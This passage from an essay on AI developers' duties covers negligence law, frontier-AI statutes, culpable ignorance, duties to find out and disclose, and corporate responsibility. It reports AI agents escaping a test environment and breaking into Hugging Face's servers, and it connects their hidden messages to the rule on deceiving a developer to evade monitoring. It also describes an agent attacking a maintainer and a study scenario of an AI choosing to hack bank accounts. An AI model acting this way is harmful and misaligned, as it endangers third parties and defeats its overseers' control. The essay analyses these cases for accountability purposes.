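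He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. This is narrower than a duty to avoid all financial or emotional harm, which might let users sue a company for retiring a model they had grown fond of. There is some precedent in a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible, because the bank knew or should have known that he was a risk.

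Ramakrishnan's other proposal, which he calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine, would make a breach easier to prove. A claimant may otherwise need an expert who understands how the company trained its model, and many such experts have worked for the leading companies or depend on them for access. Under the doctrine, a claimant would only have to show that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for instance by encouraging a user to kill himself. A jury could then find the company careless without further proof, though it would not have to.

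Ramakrishnan argues for widening the duty of care on the grounds that most people would recognise a strong moral duty here, that the victims depend on the developer's care, and that the developer made the agent that misbehaves. He also appeals to promises that developers have made to governments. Apart from the promises, these are the kinds of reasons that relational accounts give. A judge who accepted them would be creating a legal duty partly because she believed developers already had a moral one, which fits the weak version much better than the strong one.

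He doesn't think courts are enough on their own. Damages cannot deter a company from risking a disaster so large that it would go bankrupt anyway, and fear of lawsuits may discourage it from looking for dangers. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

### What the statutes require

In December 2026 two of the main statutes on frontier models are in force and two more are about to take effect.

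| Law | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to fine companies under them since August 2026 | Document the model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data; for the most powerful models, also test for and reduce serious risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents |
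| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Register with the state, publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when releasing a model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Much the same as California's law, plus independent audits |

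None of the three state laws compared in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* requires a developer to get a licence before training a model. As the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes, the laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a document in which the company explains how it will assess and reduce the worst risks. The company largely decides what goes into it, but in New York it must then keep the commitments it makes there, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes.

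The state laws apply only to large models and, for many duties, only to large companies. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, New York and California use the same thresholds. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million. The EU has a lower threshold and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. New York's law concentrates on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without human oversight.

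The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, with a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for some failures to file. The American penalties would have little financial effect on a company with tens of billions in revenue, though it might care about the publicity.

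Only the state can enforce the RAISE Act, and it can act before anyone is hurt. A hospital harmed because a developer ignored its own safety framework cannot sue under the Act. But the Act does not limit the hospital's other legal remedies, so it can still seek compensation under negligence law.

### What institutions add

The duties in the table are more definite than a general duty to be careful. "Report within 72 hours" gives an engineer a clear deadline, which "warn people promptly" does not. According to National Law Review, the 72 hours start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. Legislation rarely settles everything at once. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was still discussing the choices California faced in implementing it, though there was at least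 someone to make those choices.

Institutions also identify who has the duty. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it, and each can blame the others. The RAISE Act assigns its reporting duty to whoever trains a qualifying model. Petrin's *Corporate Accountability for AI* finds that courts have so far treated harms involving AI as the responsibility of the companies that develop and deploy it.

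A common rule also treats companies equally. If each developer decided for itself how much testing morality required, the conscientious ones would spend months on it while their rivals released models. The people at risk would also have unequal protection, depending on whose model they encountered. Finally, institutions can provide a remedy. Hugging Face may be right that OpenAI wronged it, but it would need an institution such as a court to make OpenAI pay for the investigation of Hugging Face's servers.

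These advantages are real, but most of them show only that institutions improve on moral duties, not that there are no such duties. A timetable makes it easier to meet a friend at the station, but you had a reason to meet her before you looked at it. Defenders of the strong version would have to add that a duty without definite content or a remedy is not a duty. That seems too strict. Parents have a duty to prepare their children for adult life, although nobody can specify exactly what this involves and no court compensates a child whose parents did it badly.

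Even the equality is imperfect, because a company with $400 million in revenue could train a model as dangerous as a larger rival's and have fewer duties in New York. A hospital is in just as much danger from the smaller company's model, so the revenue threshold cannot mark where the moral duty begins, though legislators may have good reasons to spare smaller companies the paperwork.

### Slow, conflicting and negotiated laws

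Statutes take time to pass and come into force. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed a final amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. Meanwhile, developers kept releasing more capable models. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objects to a federal proposal that would restrict new state laws for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI."

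A defender of the strong version can answer that negligence law is general and so covers new technology from the first day. However, its details also develop slowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that parties settle most viable claims before a court decides anything. The strong version implies that, until courts close the gaps Ramakrishnan describes, a developer whose agent defrauds people has no special duty to them. On the weak version, the developer already has a duty to take care that its agents do not commit fraud, and the courts are late in recognising it.

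Laws can also differ from place to place, though this is often merely inconvenient. For example, a developer can satisfy both New York and California by reporting an incident within 72 hours. But some requirements conflict. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, complained to the same panel about online safety rules that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. A company that cannot satisfy both requirements may have to leave the state. If law were the only source of its duties, the company would have to choose between the rules by asking which takes precedence, without considering which better protects the child.

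Whether federal or state AI law takes precedence is in dispute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. Congress could still pass one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in July, would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the two members, Lori Trahan, has since proposed to let state laws survive if they protect people better than the federal one. Someone would then have to decide which law protects people better, which requires some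 idea of what people ought to be protected from.

Companies also help to write the rules that bind them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost some of its safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, from the New York Governor's Office, quotes Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's bill, as saying that supporters had defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". Companies know things that legislators need to know, and they do not always push for weaker rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that after the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI asked for a stricter version of SB 53, which it had opposed.

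This is awkward for the strong version in either case. If developers' special duties come only from laws, a company that successfully lobbies against a testing requirement owes no one those tests. It would be as if Ana could reduce her debt to Ben by persuading a third person to rewrite it. Courts may be somewhat harder to influence, since there are many across different states, but companies can also lobby legislatures to change tort law.

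### When the law is too weak

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, says it was a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. People often criticize laws in this way, and they seem to be measuring the law against a standard that it did not create.

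Defenders of the strong version can accept this. A law may be bad even though nobody has neglected a duty. If a government builds too few hospitals, it has made a mistake, but a citizen who did not build one has done nothing wrong. Wiener may likewise mean only that a broader law would have prevented more harm. To refute the strong version, we need a case in which we would blame the company as well as the legislature. The case must also involve a special duty, because defenders of the strong version already accept that developers must not endanger strangers.

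Suppose OpenAI had discovered that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, said nothing and let the police search for a human hacker. It would have wronged Hugging Face, and we can know that without consulting a statute. The duty to come forward is special because OpenAI would have had it as the company whose agents created the danger. The strong version is therefore false as it stands. Its supporters could defend it by counting ordinary moral expectations as an institution, but they would then disagree with other accounts about very little.

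The weak version avoids this objection because it accepts that a moral duty lies behind the law. But if that duty is vague until a law specifies it, it is unclear how a law could specify it wrongly.

A vague duty can still rule some things out. If you ask a guest to come early, one who arrives at midnight has not done as you asked, even though you never named an hour. A duty to report serious incidents promptly might permit either New York's 72 hours or California's 15 days, at least when nobody is in immediate danger, but it would not permit a year. When a law falls within the range the duty permits, it settles what developers must do in that respect, even if another law would have been slightly better. Developers still have the duty they had before if the law falls outside that range or does not cover a case.

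In negligence law, too, courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. California's legislators seem to have viewed their own statute similarly. They wrote in its findings, which Ramakrishnan quotes, that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, and such care involves more than filing the listed reports.

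So the weak version holds, but it explains only part of the duty to warn. A statute can ground the specific requirements, such as the 72-hour limit or the office that receives the report. But the duty to warn at all needs another ground, such as the danger that the developer created, and for that the weak version relies on the relational account.

### Which laws applied to OpenAI?

The statutes written for frontier models barely covered the break-in, partly because of their definitions. The RAISE Act, which shares many definitions with SB 53, was not yet in force and might not have applied anyway. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what counts as a critical safety incident, including an actual catastrophe and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in was neither. The list also includes a model deceiving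 its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether the agents' hidden messages met that condition. In Europe, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, probably including the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

California has turned to more general law. In October the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) quoted Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, even during testing. On 16 November he sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state accuses the company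 of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

No court has yet decided these allegations, but OpenAI would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm during a test. The worm escapes through a weakness in the containment and damages machines around the world. They thought the company might well be liable in negligence.

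Hugging Face could have more trouble with a negligence claim of its own. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly gets into someone's database without damaging it, forcing the owner to spend a great deal on investigation and protection. Tort law currently offers that owner no redress. Hugging Face might do better because the agents took full control of one of its servers, but much of its loss may still count as purely financial. Under Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care, courts could borrow from the federal law against computer intrusion and allow the claim.

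On the strong version, OpenAI probably breached no duty specific to frontier developers when its agents broke in. Whether it breached a more general legal duty depends on how the courts rule on nuisance, unfair practices and financial loss. Those rulings are a poor guide to whether OpenAI wronged Hugging Face, since its carelessness would be the same whichever way the courts ruled. The weak version gives the more believable answer that OpenAI already had a duty to contain its agents and probably breached it, even though no institution had specified how strong the isolation had to be or who should have been watching. If the California case reaches judgment, the court may have to say which safeguards were missing, which would give other developers a more definite standard to meet.

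## Does a developer have a duty to find out and to tell?

The mathematician W. K. Clifford began his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief* with a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old and has often needed repairs, and he has begun to doubt that it is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. So he reminds himself that it has come home from many voyages, trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and puts aside his suspicions about the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

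Clifford thinks the owner is guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford also thinks the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, though nobody would have found him out.

A company that talks itself into trusting a poorly tested model resembles this owner, but his story combines three claims about knowledge that are easy to confuse. Knowledge is a condition of blame, since we usually excuse people who could not have known they were doing harm. Superior knowledge can also ground a duty, as when only one company knows about a danger. And a duty, whatever grounds it, may require someone to investigate or disclose. The shipowner should have had the ship inspected because the passengers' lives depended on it, and this would be true even if we found some excuse for him.

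### Blame for not knowing

Ignorance is a poor excuse if it is your own fault. In her 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance*, Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He did not know the danger, but would have if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith separates the treatment from an earlier "benighting act", in which he failed to improve his knowledge. If we blame him for the injury, we trace the blame back to his failure to read the journal. A developer's benighting act might be cancelling an evaluation or failing to read its agents' logs.

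Tracing works only if the earlier failure was blameworthy. A doctor who missed the journal because he was seriously ill has a good excuse. Philosophers also disagree about whether the injury adds to the blame. If two doctors skip the same issue out of laziness and only one happens to treat such a baby, it seems odd to think much worse of him than of the other.

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen developed this idea into an argument that we blame people for acting in ignorance far too readily. Suppose an engineer releases a model without knowing that it has a dangerous flaw. She is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing, perhaps because she skipped a test. But if she didn't realise that she ought to run the test, she is to blame for skipping it only if she is to blame for that ignorance too, and so on. She is therefore to blame for the release only if at some point she knowingly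 did something wrong. Zimmerman thinks this is uncommon, so people are seldom to blame for what they do in ignorance. Rosen concludes that we can seldom be confident that they are, because a person who knowingly did wrong looks much like one who had persuaded herself it was all right.

William FitzPatrick replies that the regress can stop earlier. He thinks the engineer is to blame if we could reasonably have expected her to know better and she stayed ignorant through laziness, overconfidence or a similar vice. A case in George Sher's book *Who Knew?* supports this kind of reply. A woman leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets caught up in a dispute there and forgets the dog for hours. She never decided to neglect it, but most people would blame her. A defender of the regress argument could answer that we are reacting to the dog's suffering. That answer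 is less convincing for professionals such as the engineer, because we criticise them for careless checking even when nothing goes wrong.

The regress argument is about blame, and an engineer can be blameless for skipping a test that she still had a duty to run. Knowing wrongdoing may also be easier to show in companies than in individuals, because someone has to approve the testing budget and the release date. Ramakrishnan describes lawsuits over the suicides of ChatGPT users in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly. If the allegations are true, someone went ahead with the release knowing that the company's own safety staff thought the testing was too short, which comes close to the knowing wrongdoing that Zimmerman and Rosen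 look for.

### What superior knowledge adds

In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that one of its models had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not create these flaws, and many of the people they endanger are not its customers. But if Anthropic knows about a flaw in a hospital's software and the software's maker does not, Anthropic ought to tell the maker.

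Anthropic's knowledge alone cannot ground this duty. If I am the only person who has noticed a mistake in your crossword, I need not tell you. Anthropic has a duty because patients are in danger and giving a warning would be a small burden. The duty falls on Anthropic rather than someone else because Anthropic knows about the flaw. The danger also affects whom it should tell first. If it published the flaw immediately, attackers would learn about it too, so it should normally give the maker time to repair the software. If the maker does nothing, Anthropic may have to warn the hospital directly.

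A company may also be the only one able to find something out. Ramakrishnan points out that a few companies hold so much of the expertise and information about frontier AI that the rest of society relies on them to discover its risks. This reliance matters most for a company's own models. Many people could find a flaw in a hospital's software, but if a developer does not investigate how its unreleased model behaves, probably nobody will.

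### Lange's obligation to know

Lange derives a duty to know from the fiduciary duty of care that companies owe their long-term users. He holds that a company is in breach if it could detect a harmful pattern across many conversations and does not, because "the not-knowing is itself the violation". This applies even if nobody could have prevented the harm, and even if the company's decisions turn out to be correct.

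The company only has to make reasonable efforts, but Lange would not let it alone decide what is reasonable. If it claims that monitoring would cost too much, reviewers with no commercial tie to it should be able to examine its systems and cost estimates and publish what they find. A company that never submits its claim to that review has not met the standard.

A company might also cite privacy as an excuse if it designed its app so that it cannot read conversations and therefore cannot detect harmful patterns in them. Lange thinks this design legitimately limits the duty if the company's aim was to protect users, but evades it if the aim was to avoid finding out. He would have the company document its reasons so that others can review them. But people often have both motives, and the company may document only the better one. We could also ask whether the company tried to find out in other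 ways, such as by surveying users or studying volunteers who agreed to share their conversations.

A critic might object that the duty to know is no different from the duty not to harm people. Nobody has to monitor a pocket calculator for its effects on users' mental health, because we have no reason to expect any. The fact that a company can breach the duty to know without harming anyone doesn't help Lange. A driver who reverses without looking does wrong even if the road is empty, but only because someone might have been there. The natural duty not to endanger others already explains this.

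Lange holds that fiduciary duties go beyond avoiding harm, and a variation on the trustee case supports him. Suppose the trustee never looks at her nephew's accounts, but a bank has guaranteed the fund against any loss. The boy's money is safe, but he can still complain that she undertook to use her judgment for him and is not doing so. So a duty to find out can come from what someone has undertaken to do, as well as from a risk of harm.

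But the critic is right about strangers, because the developer has made no commitment to them. Its duty to investigate on their behalf derives from its duty not to endanger them. This derivative duty is still binding, like the driver's duty to look, but its source limits how much the developer must do. If nothing the developer could learn would change what anybody should do, it owes strangers no investigation. This will rarely excuse a developer, because it can usually delay a release, shut a system down or warn the people at risk.

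### How much is a test worth?

Suppose releasing a model would bring 10 units of benefit, but there is a 0.5 per cent chance that it has a flaw that would cause 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 5 units, so releasing it has an expected value of 5 units. Now suppose a test would catch 80 per cent of such flaws and never raise a false alarm, and that the developer would withhold any model that failed.

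There is a 0.4 per cent chance that the model has a flaw and the test catches it, in which case the developer loses the benefit but avoids the harm. The developer releases the model in the other 99.6 per cent of cases, for an expected benefit of 9.96. A flaw still gets through in 0.1 per cent of cases, for an expected harm of 1. The expected value with the test is therefore 8.96, a gain of 3.96, so the test is worth running if it costs less than that.

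If the developer receives all the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm, its loss from a flaw is 100 units. It can then expect 9.5 units without the test and 9.86 with it, a gain of 0.36. If the test costs 2 units, a developer that considers only its own interests will skip it, although running it would be better overall.

False alarms make the problem worse. If the test also fails 5 per cent of sound models, a model that fails has only about a 7.4 per cent chance of being flawed. Releasing it would cause about 74 units of expected harm for 10 units of benefit, so the developer should withhold it. But the developer's own share of that harm is only about 7.4 units, so it would gain by releasing the model anyway. Because it would ignore the result, it would not run the test even if it were free.

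Ramakrishnan gives an example in which bankruptcy limits how much of the damage a developer pays for. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a disaster that does $200 billion of damage. Spending $50 million on safety would reduce the chance of this disaster to 0.5 per cent, and spending $200 million would reduce it to 0.1 per cent. The extra $150 million would therefore reduce the expected damage by $800 million. But if the developer had to pay for the damage however careful it was, the extra spending would save it at most $20 million, because it can lose no more than its assets. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives it a better incentive, because the extra precautions might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care and so owes nothing.

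These calculations show why we cannot rely on self-interest to make developers test. They do not fully settle how much testing developers owe, because adding up everyone's gains and losses ignores who bears the risk. If the people in danger get none of the benefit, the developer may owe them a test that costs more than 3.96 units.

### Skipping a test and ignoring its result

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, compared how people judge a developer that tested too little with how they judge one that ignored its test results. In this online experiment, one of five in the study, 160 people from Britain and the United States read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. Of those whose answers were analysed, 81 read that tests had shown the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but the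 developer had released it anyway to beat its competitors. The other 78 read that the developer had not done enough security testing, and that experts thought proper tests could have anticipated the failure. Participants then rated the developer from 0 to 100.

| Rating of the developer | Ignored its results | Tested too little | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | 77.8 | 82.2 | 0.290 |
| How far it caused the losses | 77.9 | 81.8 | 0.337 |
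| How far it could foresee them | 80.8 | 61.7 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two stories really had the same effect. Participants thought the developer that had tested too little was less able to foresee the losses, but they did not blame it significantly less. We would expect this if people trace blame back to an earlier failure to inquire.

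The two stories also differed in what the user asked for and what the system decided by itself. In the story about ignored results, a malicious user told the system to break into the bank. In the other, the user only asked it to make money quickly, and the system decided to hack the accounts while he was out. Participants gave the malicious user an average blame rating of 88 and the careless one only 36. If the malicious user drew some blame away from the developer, people may think that ignoring results is worse than not testing, and the difference between the users may have hidden this. An experiment that isolates the developer's conduct would have to keep the user and the system the same in both stories.

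Even without this problem, the result would not show that people judge the two developers equally. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and Carro and Lagnado did not test for equivalence. Given how widely individual ratings varied, the developer that tested too little might in fact receive anywhere from about 4 points less blame than the other to about 13 points more. The study also measures what people think, which may help predict how a jury will react but does not establish what a developer owes.

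The experiment offers some evidence that people will still blame developers when an AI system acts by itself. In the story where the system chose to hack the bank, participants blamed the developer more than the system, by 82 to 68. The law may be less straightforward. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that an AI system's autonomy obscures the foreseeability and intent on which legal fault traditionally depends. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because no reasonable precaution was available.

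Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a system may itself be careless. He found that developers answered claims about their models' dangerous behaviour by saying that they had taken reasonable precautions. He found no case in which a developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour. His reply also seems morally right. Clifford's shipowner could not have defended himself by proving that no inspector could examine the hull, because he could have kept the ship in port.

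### Why a company may prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan warns that fear of being sued can discourage companies from investigating their products. Careful testing may help a company show that it took reasonable care, but the records may also help victims prove that its product injured them. If the records show that the company knew about the risk, it may also have to pay punitive damages. Companies have always had this problem with dangerous products such as toxic chemicals, but Ramakrishnan finds it more disturbing with AI because we depend so heavily on developers to discover the risks.

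The testing example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose test records help victims so much that a developer pays for half of any harm if it has tested, and still a tenth if it has not. The developer can expect to gain 9.5 units if it does not test and 9.46 if it does, so it would now refuse even a free test that never raised a false alarm.

Liability can also affect how a company releases a model. If people use the model through the company's own servers, the company can keep records of what they do with it. If anyone can download the model, a victim of a cyberattack may be unable to prove that the attacker used it. Ramakrishnan points out that a company may therefore have a reason to let anyone download its model, even though this makes misuse more likely. He doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but they would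 still have to prove causation, so evidence of what the model had done would cost the company even more.

A duty to disclose would help outsiders learn what companies already know, but by itself it might give a company another reason not to look for problems. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, for example, starts only when the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred. Developers should therefore have a duty to find out as well as a duty to tell.

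One of Ramakrishnan's proposals combines the two. A developer that wrongfully injured someone would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident. He suggests a similar penalty for developers that had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. Suppose that, in the example, such a penalty made a developer that skipped the test pay for half the harm as well. It could then expect 7.5 units without the test and 9.46 with it, so it would pay up to 1.96 for the test. Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties would be enough, which is one reason he also favours regulation in advance.

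The law also has a concept of wilful blindness, which covers people who deliberately avoid learning an inconvenient fact. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, suggests that a company's failure to run a quick and inexpensive search could be evidence of it. Perrier proposes to measure what a company knows by how quickly and reliably it could find something out:

score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + search time ÷ reference time)

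The company counts as knowing a fact if its best available search scores above a threshold that depends on the legal standard and the stakes. With a reference time of one hour, a six-minute search that is right 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.82, while an equally reliable search that takes 160 hours scores less than 0.01.

It seems wrong to call this knowledge. I do not know every telephone number I could look up in ten seconds. The score is more useful as a measure of how weak a company's excuse is for not having found something out. The score also leaves out the need for somebody to think of the question before the search can begin, which is a common difficulty in large organisations.

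### The warning signs in May

OpenAI says one of its teams saw the agents reaching the internet about six weeks before the break-in. Whether OpenAI "knew" depends partly on how we attribute knowledge to a company. Perrier describes two legal approaches. The first combines what different employees know, which would imply that OpenAI knew in May what its team had seen. The second counts only what the people who direct the company know, and they may not have known until July. But even if OpenAI did not know, it may have had a duty to find out.

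OpenAI probably had a duty to investigate. It was running these agents with reduced safeguards, so outsiders' safety depended on keeping them isolated. Evidence that the agents were reaching the internet suggested that the isolation might have failed. In the testing example, releasing an untested model does more expected harm than good once the chance of a flaw exceeds 1 per cent. Similarly, a warning sign can make a worthwhile test too dangerous to continue until somebody has investigated. OpenAI could have paused its evaluations for a few days to check the network, and the delay would have been minor compared with the harm such agents might do.

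Agents were reaching the internet from an environment that was meant to prevent exactly that, and the team did not need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to realise that someone should check. OpenAI could object that this is hindsight, since a large company sees many strange signals, most of them harmless, and cannot stop work for each one. That would be a good answer for an unexplained slowdown or a corrupted file, but it is a weak one for a failure of the containment itself.

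The case against OpenAI is stronger after the July outage, because some colleagues of the leaders who handled the outage already knew part of what the agents had been doing. The leaders might have learned this just by messaging the teams working with the agents. OpenAI breached its duty to find out when it resumed the evaluations, unless someone made a serious inquiry that the company has not described.

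It is harder to say whether anyone was to blame. Nothing OpenAI has disclosed shows that somebody there suppressed their doubts, as Clifford's shipowner did. If OpenAI is right that its staff misunderstood the signs, Zimmerman might conclude that nobody was to blame. FitzPatrick would ask whether the staff could reasonably have been expected to do better. It may well be reasonable to expect that of people supervising a test of agents that could break into computers.

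The duty to tell applied first inside the company. In May, nobody could have known that Hugging Face in particular would need a warning, but the team could have told whoever was able to stop the evaluations. If an investigation had then shown that the agents had already entered someone else's systems, OpenAI would have owed the owners a prompt warning. OpenAI later disclosed what its staff had seen in May, which may have helped California argue that the attack was foreseeable. The disclosure was still right, because the people its agents had endangered needed to know how the failure happened, and other developers could check their own tests for the same signs.

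## Who bears the duty: the company, its leaders or its staff?

The claim that OpenAI should have investigated leaves open who at OpenAI should have done it. One team saw the agents reaching the internet in May, and other people resumed the evaluations after the outage in July. Their leaders presumably decided how many staff would watch the tests and whom those staff had to inform.

Who bears a duty depends partly on what grounds it. A duty that comes with a role falls on whoever holds the role and passes to their successor. A duty grounded in knowledge falls on the people who know, who may be junior and may each know only part of the relevant facts. The demands that Løgstrup and Levinas describe arise when one person meets another, which a company never does. A promise made in a company's name seems to bind the company itself, but it can do so only if companies can have duties.

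### Can a company have duties of its own?

The philosopher Peter French argued in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984) that a company itself can bear moral responsibility. Every company has what he calls an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's. Suppose a board follows those rules and votes to release a model. One director wants a bonus, another wants to please the chair and a third likes the product, but the company's own reason, set out in its plans, is to enter a new market. French concludes that the company has intentions of its own and can be held responsible for acting on them.

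In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit show that a company's judgement can differ from what most of its directors think. Suppose a company's policy is to release a model if and only if the model has passed its security tests and the monitoring works.

| | Has it passed the tests? | Does the monitoring work? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
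| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If a board adopted the majority's answer to every question, it would contradict itself, because it would accept both conditions but reject the release that its policy then requires. It can avoid this by voting only on the conditions and applying the policy, but it will then release a model that two of its three directors think it should hold back. List and Pettit argue that a group can be responsible for what it does if it can form consistent judgements, weigh reasons and control its conduct. They add that if we held only individuals responsible, people could organise their business so that no one person was ever at fault for serious harm.

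Pettit has discussed the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized outside the port, killing 193 people. Crew members had made mistakes, but the official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. Its managers had dismissed captains' requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut.

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez replied to French that only individuals can be morally responsible. An act begins with an intention in someone's mind, and the same person carries it out with her own body. A company has no mind, and the bodies that act for it belong to its staff, so "the company decided" is a convenient way to describe what they did together. On this view, the three directors cannot blame their voting procedure for the release, because they chose the procedure and could vote again. Critics also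 object that punishing a company hurts employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong.

Velasquez is right that a company does nothing unless somebody acts, but this shows only that a company needs people to fulfil its duties. Suppose OpenAI owes Hugging Face the cost of investigating the break-in, and everyone involved in the test resigns before OpenAI has paid. The debt remains, and their replacements must pay it from the company's funds, although they had no part in the break-in. The simplest explanation is that the company owes the money and the replacements now run it.

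An AI company's leaders and staff have duties, as does the company itself. The company can test a model only if its leaders set aside the time and its engineers do the work, so its duty to test gives both groups a duty to do their part. Leaders and staff also have a natural duty not to endanger strangers, and signing an employment contract does not remove it.

### Many hands

It is often hard to tell whose failure led to a harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits the problem of "many hands", which co-author Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions. Different groups write different parts of a program, the program depends on software written by others, and a fault may lie in the hardware.

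Machine learning involves even more people. One group defines the task and chooses the data, another picks the type of model, another trains many versions and selects the best, and another monitors it after release. Many companies also start from a model that a different company has trained. If the finished system discriminates against women, the bias may have entered with the data and grown when someone selected the version with the best average score. Cooper and colleagues still think people can solve the technical problem of tracing such harms. Companies can help by recording who decided what.

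Records are less useful when everyone had a small part and a fair excuse. According to OpenAI, neither the team that saw the traffic in May nor the leaders who handled the July outage had all the relevant information. But a company's leaders are responsible for making sure that warning signs reach people who can stop a test. A chief executive who never received a warning may have a good excuse for not acting on it, but she has a much weaker excuse for running dangerous tests without a reliable way for warnings to reach her.

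### Too few people responsible, or too many?

The "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for what an AI system does, has a counterpart for accountability. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make it impossible to hold anyone to account, however hard people try. They derived 20 conditions that contribute to this from published research and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent had attacked the maintainer of a software project for rejecting its code, and nobody could identify the person operating it.

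But that person had a duty to control the agent, just as a hit-and-run driver had a duty to stop, even if we cannot hold either to account until we find them. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes. So if a developer could have built an agent with a traceable operator, we can ask why it did not.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the real difficulty is an abundance of responsible people. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed. On Kiener's account, a person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against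 that kind of harm.

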